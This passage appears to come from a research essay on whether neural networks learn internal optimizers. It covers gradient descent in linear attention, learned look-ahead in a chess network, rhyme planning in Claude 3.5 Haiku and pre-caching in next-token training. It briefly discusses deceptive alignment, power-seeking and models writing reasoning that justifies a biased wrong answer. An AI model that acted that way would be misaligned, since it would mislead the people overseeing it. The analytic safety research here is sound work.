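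A linear attention layer's architecture, as well as its trained weights, fixes its objective. If three examples all have input 1 and their labels are 1, 1 and 7, the slope with the lowest squared error is the mean label, 3, and the slope with the lowest absolute error is the median, 1. At a slope of 2, the labels minus the predictions are −1, −1 and 5. A gradient step on the squared error is proportional to the sum of these differences, 3, and raises the slope, while a step on the absolute error is proportional to the sum of their signs, −1, and lowers it. A linear attention layer can compute the differences, but no choice of its matrices can turn them into signs, so it cannot take the second kind of step.

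This supports nostalgebraist's description of the network. But a hand-written program that repeats the gradient formula for linear regression until it converges isn't retargetable either, and most people would call it an optimizer. The charge of vacuity also doesn't apply here, because the squared error predicts the layer's output on new prompts and wasn't chosen after the fact to fit whatever the layer did. Applying the layer repeatedly with damped updates also lowers the error further. nostalgebraist accepts that it is meaningful to say the network implements "gradient descent on squared error" as a single fixed operation.

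The remaining dispute is over explicit representation of the objective, which a one-layer network lacks. It takes one step from a fixed starting point, without computing the loss or comparing candidates. Deeper networks are less clear. In Vladymyrov and colleagues' linear networks, the term that adapts to noise sums the squares of the label slots, which in later layers contain scaled errors. That sum is proportional to the current inner loss, so the activations contain the value of the objective, but the network uses it to adjust its predictions, not to choose among candidates.

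Whether a system's objective is separate from its search procedure matters for safety. If it is separate, training or a new situation could change the objective while leaving a general search procedure intact, which would produce a capable system with the wrong goal. If the objective is built into each step, changing it means changing the procedure too.

### A circuit that switches between objectives

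The summary's author accepted that retargetability is a reasonable requirement but asked where the boundary lies. For example, would a transformer qualify if it could perform gradient descent on the absolute error, the squared error or the largest error, depending on the prompt? Would it qualify if the choice depended on a parameter inside the network instead? The author suspected there may be no clear cutoff, as with most definitions in the field.

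Transformers can have such a switch. Bai and colleagues construct a transformer that chooses between logistic regression and least squares, which minimize different losses. But both procedures and the test that picks between them are built into the weights, so adding another loss would require new weights. This makes the construction closer to several fixed optimizers than to one that accepts any objective.

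A more flexible circuit could store a number $p$ in its activations and use the update

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(r_i)\,|r_i|^{\,p-1}\,x_i,\qquad r_i=y_i-wx_i$$

With $p=2$ this is gradient descent on the squared error, and with $p=1$ on the absolute error. As $p$ grows, the minimum approaches the slope with the smallest maximum error. For the labels 1, 1 and 7, the best slope is 3 with $p=2$, 1 with $p=1$, and 4 in the limit of large $p$. The objective would then be a separate quantity, though still chosen from a narrow family, and changing it would leave the rest of the circuit the same.

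Researchers could test for an explicit objective by looking for an activation that encodes the loss, changing that activation, and checking whether the predictions on many different prompts become those of the new loss. A positive result would be much stronger evidence than a match with gradient descent on one fixed loss. None of the experiments on regression-trained transformers described so far includes such a test.

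### Does the process weigh consequences?

Another participant in the discussion thought the definition missed the point. Much of the worry about optimizers comes from the idea that almost any goal about the world gives an optimizer a reason to acquire power and resources. But an optimizer that does not evaluate the real-world results of its options has no such reason, however well it optimizes.

The summary's author replied that it would be odd to reserve the word "optimizer" for power-seeking systems, because gradient descent would then not count as one. The critic accepted this use of the word but still disagreed about the danger. A further comment accepted that these networks only optimize how well an internal model fits the data in the context, but said that the result still matters for arguments about deceptive alignment, because sceptics could no longer claim that an internal optimization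 algorithm is too inefficient or unnatural for training to find. They could still argue that training favours optimizers that predict over optimizers that act on the world.

The mathematics supports the critic's description. The search, if we call it that, is over inner models, and it doesn't compare possible predictions by what would happen next. When a network generates text, its outputs affect its later inputs, so producing a long run of zeros, which is very easy to predict, would make its future task easier. But this kind of optimizer wouldn't favor zeros for that reason, because no term in its loss refers to the future.

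The result only partly removes the sceptics' objection. It shows that ordinary training can find a simple optimization step, but gives little evidence about how easily training would find a search procedure that is not already close to what the architecture computes.

### What the inner objective is and how long it lasts

The inner objective is a squared error on the pairs in the context. Its form persists in the weights, but the data and the fitted model last for only one forward pass. The objective doesn't refer to later sequences or later versions of the network, so the construction doesn't meet the first of the three conditions for deceptive alignment. It doesn't meet the other two either, because it contains no representation of the training process or of when training will end.

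The inner objective can still diverge from the base objective. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the only example has input 0.1 and a noisy label of 0.6. A slope of 6 fits this example perfectly, so the inner loss is zero, but for a query of 1 the model predicts 6 when the true value is 1. Error on past data is a proxy for error on the next element, and here optimizing the proxy fully makes the prediction worse. This is a kind of proxy alignment in the 2019 paper's terms, but in practice it is ordinary overfitting. A well-trained network limits overfitting by doing something closer to ridge regression.

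It can also differ from what a user wants. If the labels are 1, 1 and 7 and the 7 is a typo, the user probably wants a slope of 1, but least squares gives 3. The false pairs between a label and the next input cause a similar failure, because the network fits relationships the user never meant to demonstrate.

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* describes a harder problem that arises with language. The question "What is the capital of Germany?" could be followed by "Berlin", by more quiz questions or by a remark about how dull geography is. The post argues that examples in a prompt mostly serve to identify which of these tasks the model faces, since it has already learned the answer. A regression prompt leaves no such doubt. The post also raises the question of how a model would get from a prompt in ordinary language to a loss, and nostalgebraist makes a related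 point. If in-context learning in real language models involves working out the objective from the context, then a network with a fixed objective can't explain it. A language model might still use a regression step for part of the work, but another part of its computation would identify the task, and a misunderstanding of the user would arise there.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The planning systems that Hubinger and colleagues describe search over actions and their results. Chess is a natural place to look for this kind of search, because they predicted in their 2019 paper that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

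Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine also uses a programmed search, but the policy network alone proposes a move in one forward pass. It is a transformer that treats each square like a token, so the researchers could look for information about a future move on the squares involved in it. They used tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves.

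They then replaced activations on individual squares and measured the effect on the network's chosen move. The effect was unusually large for squares where later moves of the best line would land. Some attention heads carried information between the squares of later and earlier moves, and a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. This is stronger evidence than probing alone, because the interventions show that the network's choice depends on information about future moves.

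Cruz (2025) extended the tests in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at different distances. Cruz also found evidence that it considers several possible lines. How far it looked ahead depended strongly on the position.

Considering several lines is closer to search than representing only the best one. To meet the 2019 definition, the network would also have to score the lines by an objective and use those scores to choose between them. These results do not identify such a score. A network could learn to recognize combinations several moves long and represent their later moves without comparing alternatives in any general way.

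A learned look-ahead procedure also may not determine what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concluded that learned priors override the look-ahead. If so, finding a search process inside a model would not be enough to predict its behaviour, even if we knew what the search was for.

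Unlike a language model, Leela trains on games against itself, and its policy network learns to match the moves preferred by the programmed tree search. Its training targets therefore contain the output of a search, though not the steps. This makes the result weaker evidence about next-token prediction on text, most of which doesn't come from a search program.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes a test with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented words that rhyme with "grab it", and it then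 ended that line with "rabbit".

This was a close study of one model. *What's the plan?* (2026) developed simpler methods and applied them to many models. Altering a model's activations before the target word could change the rhyme at the end of a line or the answer to a question. The paper also found circuits that parallel those in Haiku. The models therefore appear to represent a later word in advance and choose earlier words to suit it.

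*What's the Plan?* also cites work on unreliable explanations as evidence of planning. When experimenters bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes reasoning that justifies that answer. To do so, it must have represented the answer before writing the reasoning.

Writing a line towards a word chosen in advance resembles planning more than fitting a regression does, since the chosen word affects which words the model produces before it. But the model could get a single target word from a learned association between a line ending and its common rhymes. To show that the model searches, researchers would need to find that it compares several candidate endings by how well each would work, and that changing the comparison changes its choice.

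### How next-token training can reward preparation

At first sight, next-token prediction gives a model no reason to prepare for later words, because each prediction is scored only on the next token. But in a transformer, later positions can attend to what earlier positions computed. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ stand for the weights as used at position $i$. The gradient that updates the weights is

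$$\nabla L=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial\theta_i}$$

The terms with $j>i$ reward computation at one position for reducing errors at later ones. Training can therefore produce features that don't help predict the next token but do help predict later ones.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this pre-caching and contrasts it with a simpler explanation, "breadcrumbs", in which the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful for later ones. If a text is about cooking, representing the topic helps the model predict both the next word and words ten positions later, even if it isn't preparing for the later ones.

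To separate the two, the researchers used myopic training, which keeps only the terms with $j=i$. If a model trained this way predicts about as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching contributes little. They found little pre-caching in GPT-2 on natural text, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation, but it became more important with scale and was no longer negligible in larger models. They also built a synthetic task that a model can complete only by pre-caching.

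Pre-caching falls well short of search, because a model can store an intermediate result for later use without comparing options. Still, the measure shows whether next-token training gives a model something that a purely short-sighted objective would not.

A later study, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), is more sceptical about look-ahead. The researchers trained linear maps on the activations of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. At every distance, the more a feature looked like a product of pre-caching, the less the maps tended to rely on it. They relied more on features that served the next prediction directly, which the paper calls strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

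The Gemma result is good evidence about why later tokens can be read from a model's activations in general. It doesn't rule out planning in particular cases, because a mechanism that is active mainly at the end of a line of verse would barely affect an average over ordinary text. A linear map could also miss preparation that later layers decode in a more complicated way. The result is therefore compatible with the rhyme experiments. Most of what looks like anticipation may be a by-product of predicting the next token, while some tasks require the model to prepare for later tokens.

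*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) supports this dependence on the task. It compressed the computation that a model performs on a prompt into short codes, then measured how much information the codes contained about each token the model later generated. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information mostly concerned the next few tokens and steadily declined for later ones. On path-finding problems, the codes contained comparatively high information about tokens further ahead, whether the model was trained to predict only the next token or several at once. The measure is correlational, so it can't show that a model used the information, but the difference fits the 2019 argument that search is more useful for some tasks than others.

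Among the models in these studies, GPT-2 and the next-token versions of the path-finding networks were trained by prediction alone. They contain some information about later tokens but provide the weakest evidence of planning. Leela learned from the results of a programmed search, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after learning to predict text, so we can't tell from either what prediction alone produces.

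Most deployed language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers or completed tasks and so favours choices with later benefits more directly than next-token prediction does. A firm answer about next-token prediction would therefore not settle whether those models are optimizers in the sense that worried Hubinger and colleagues.
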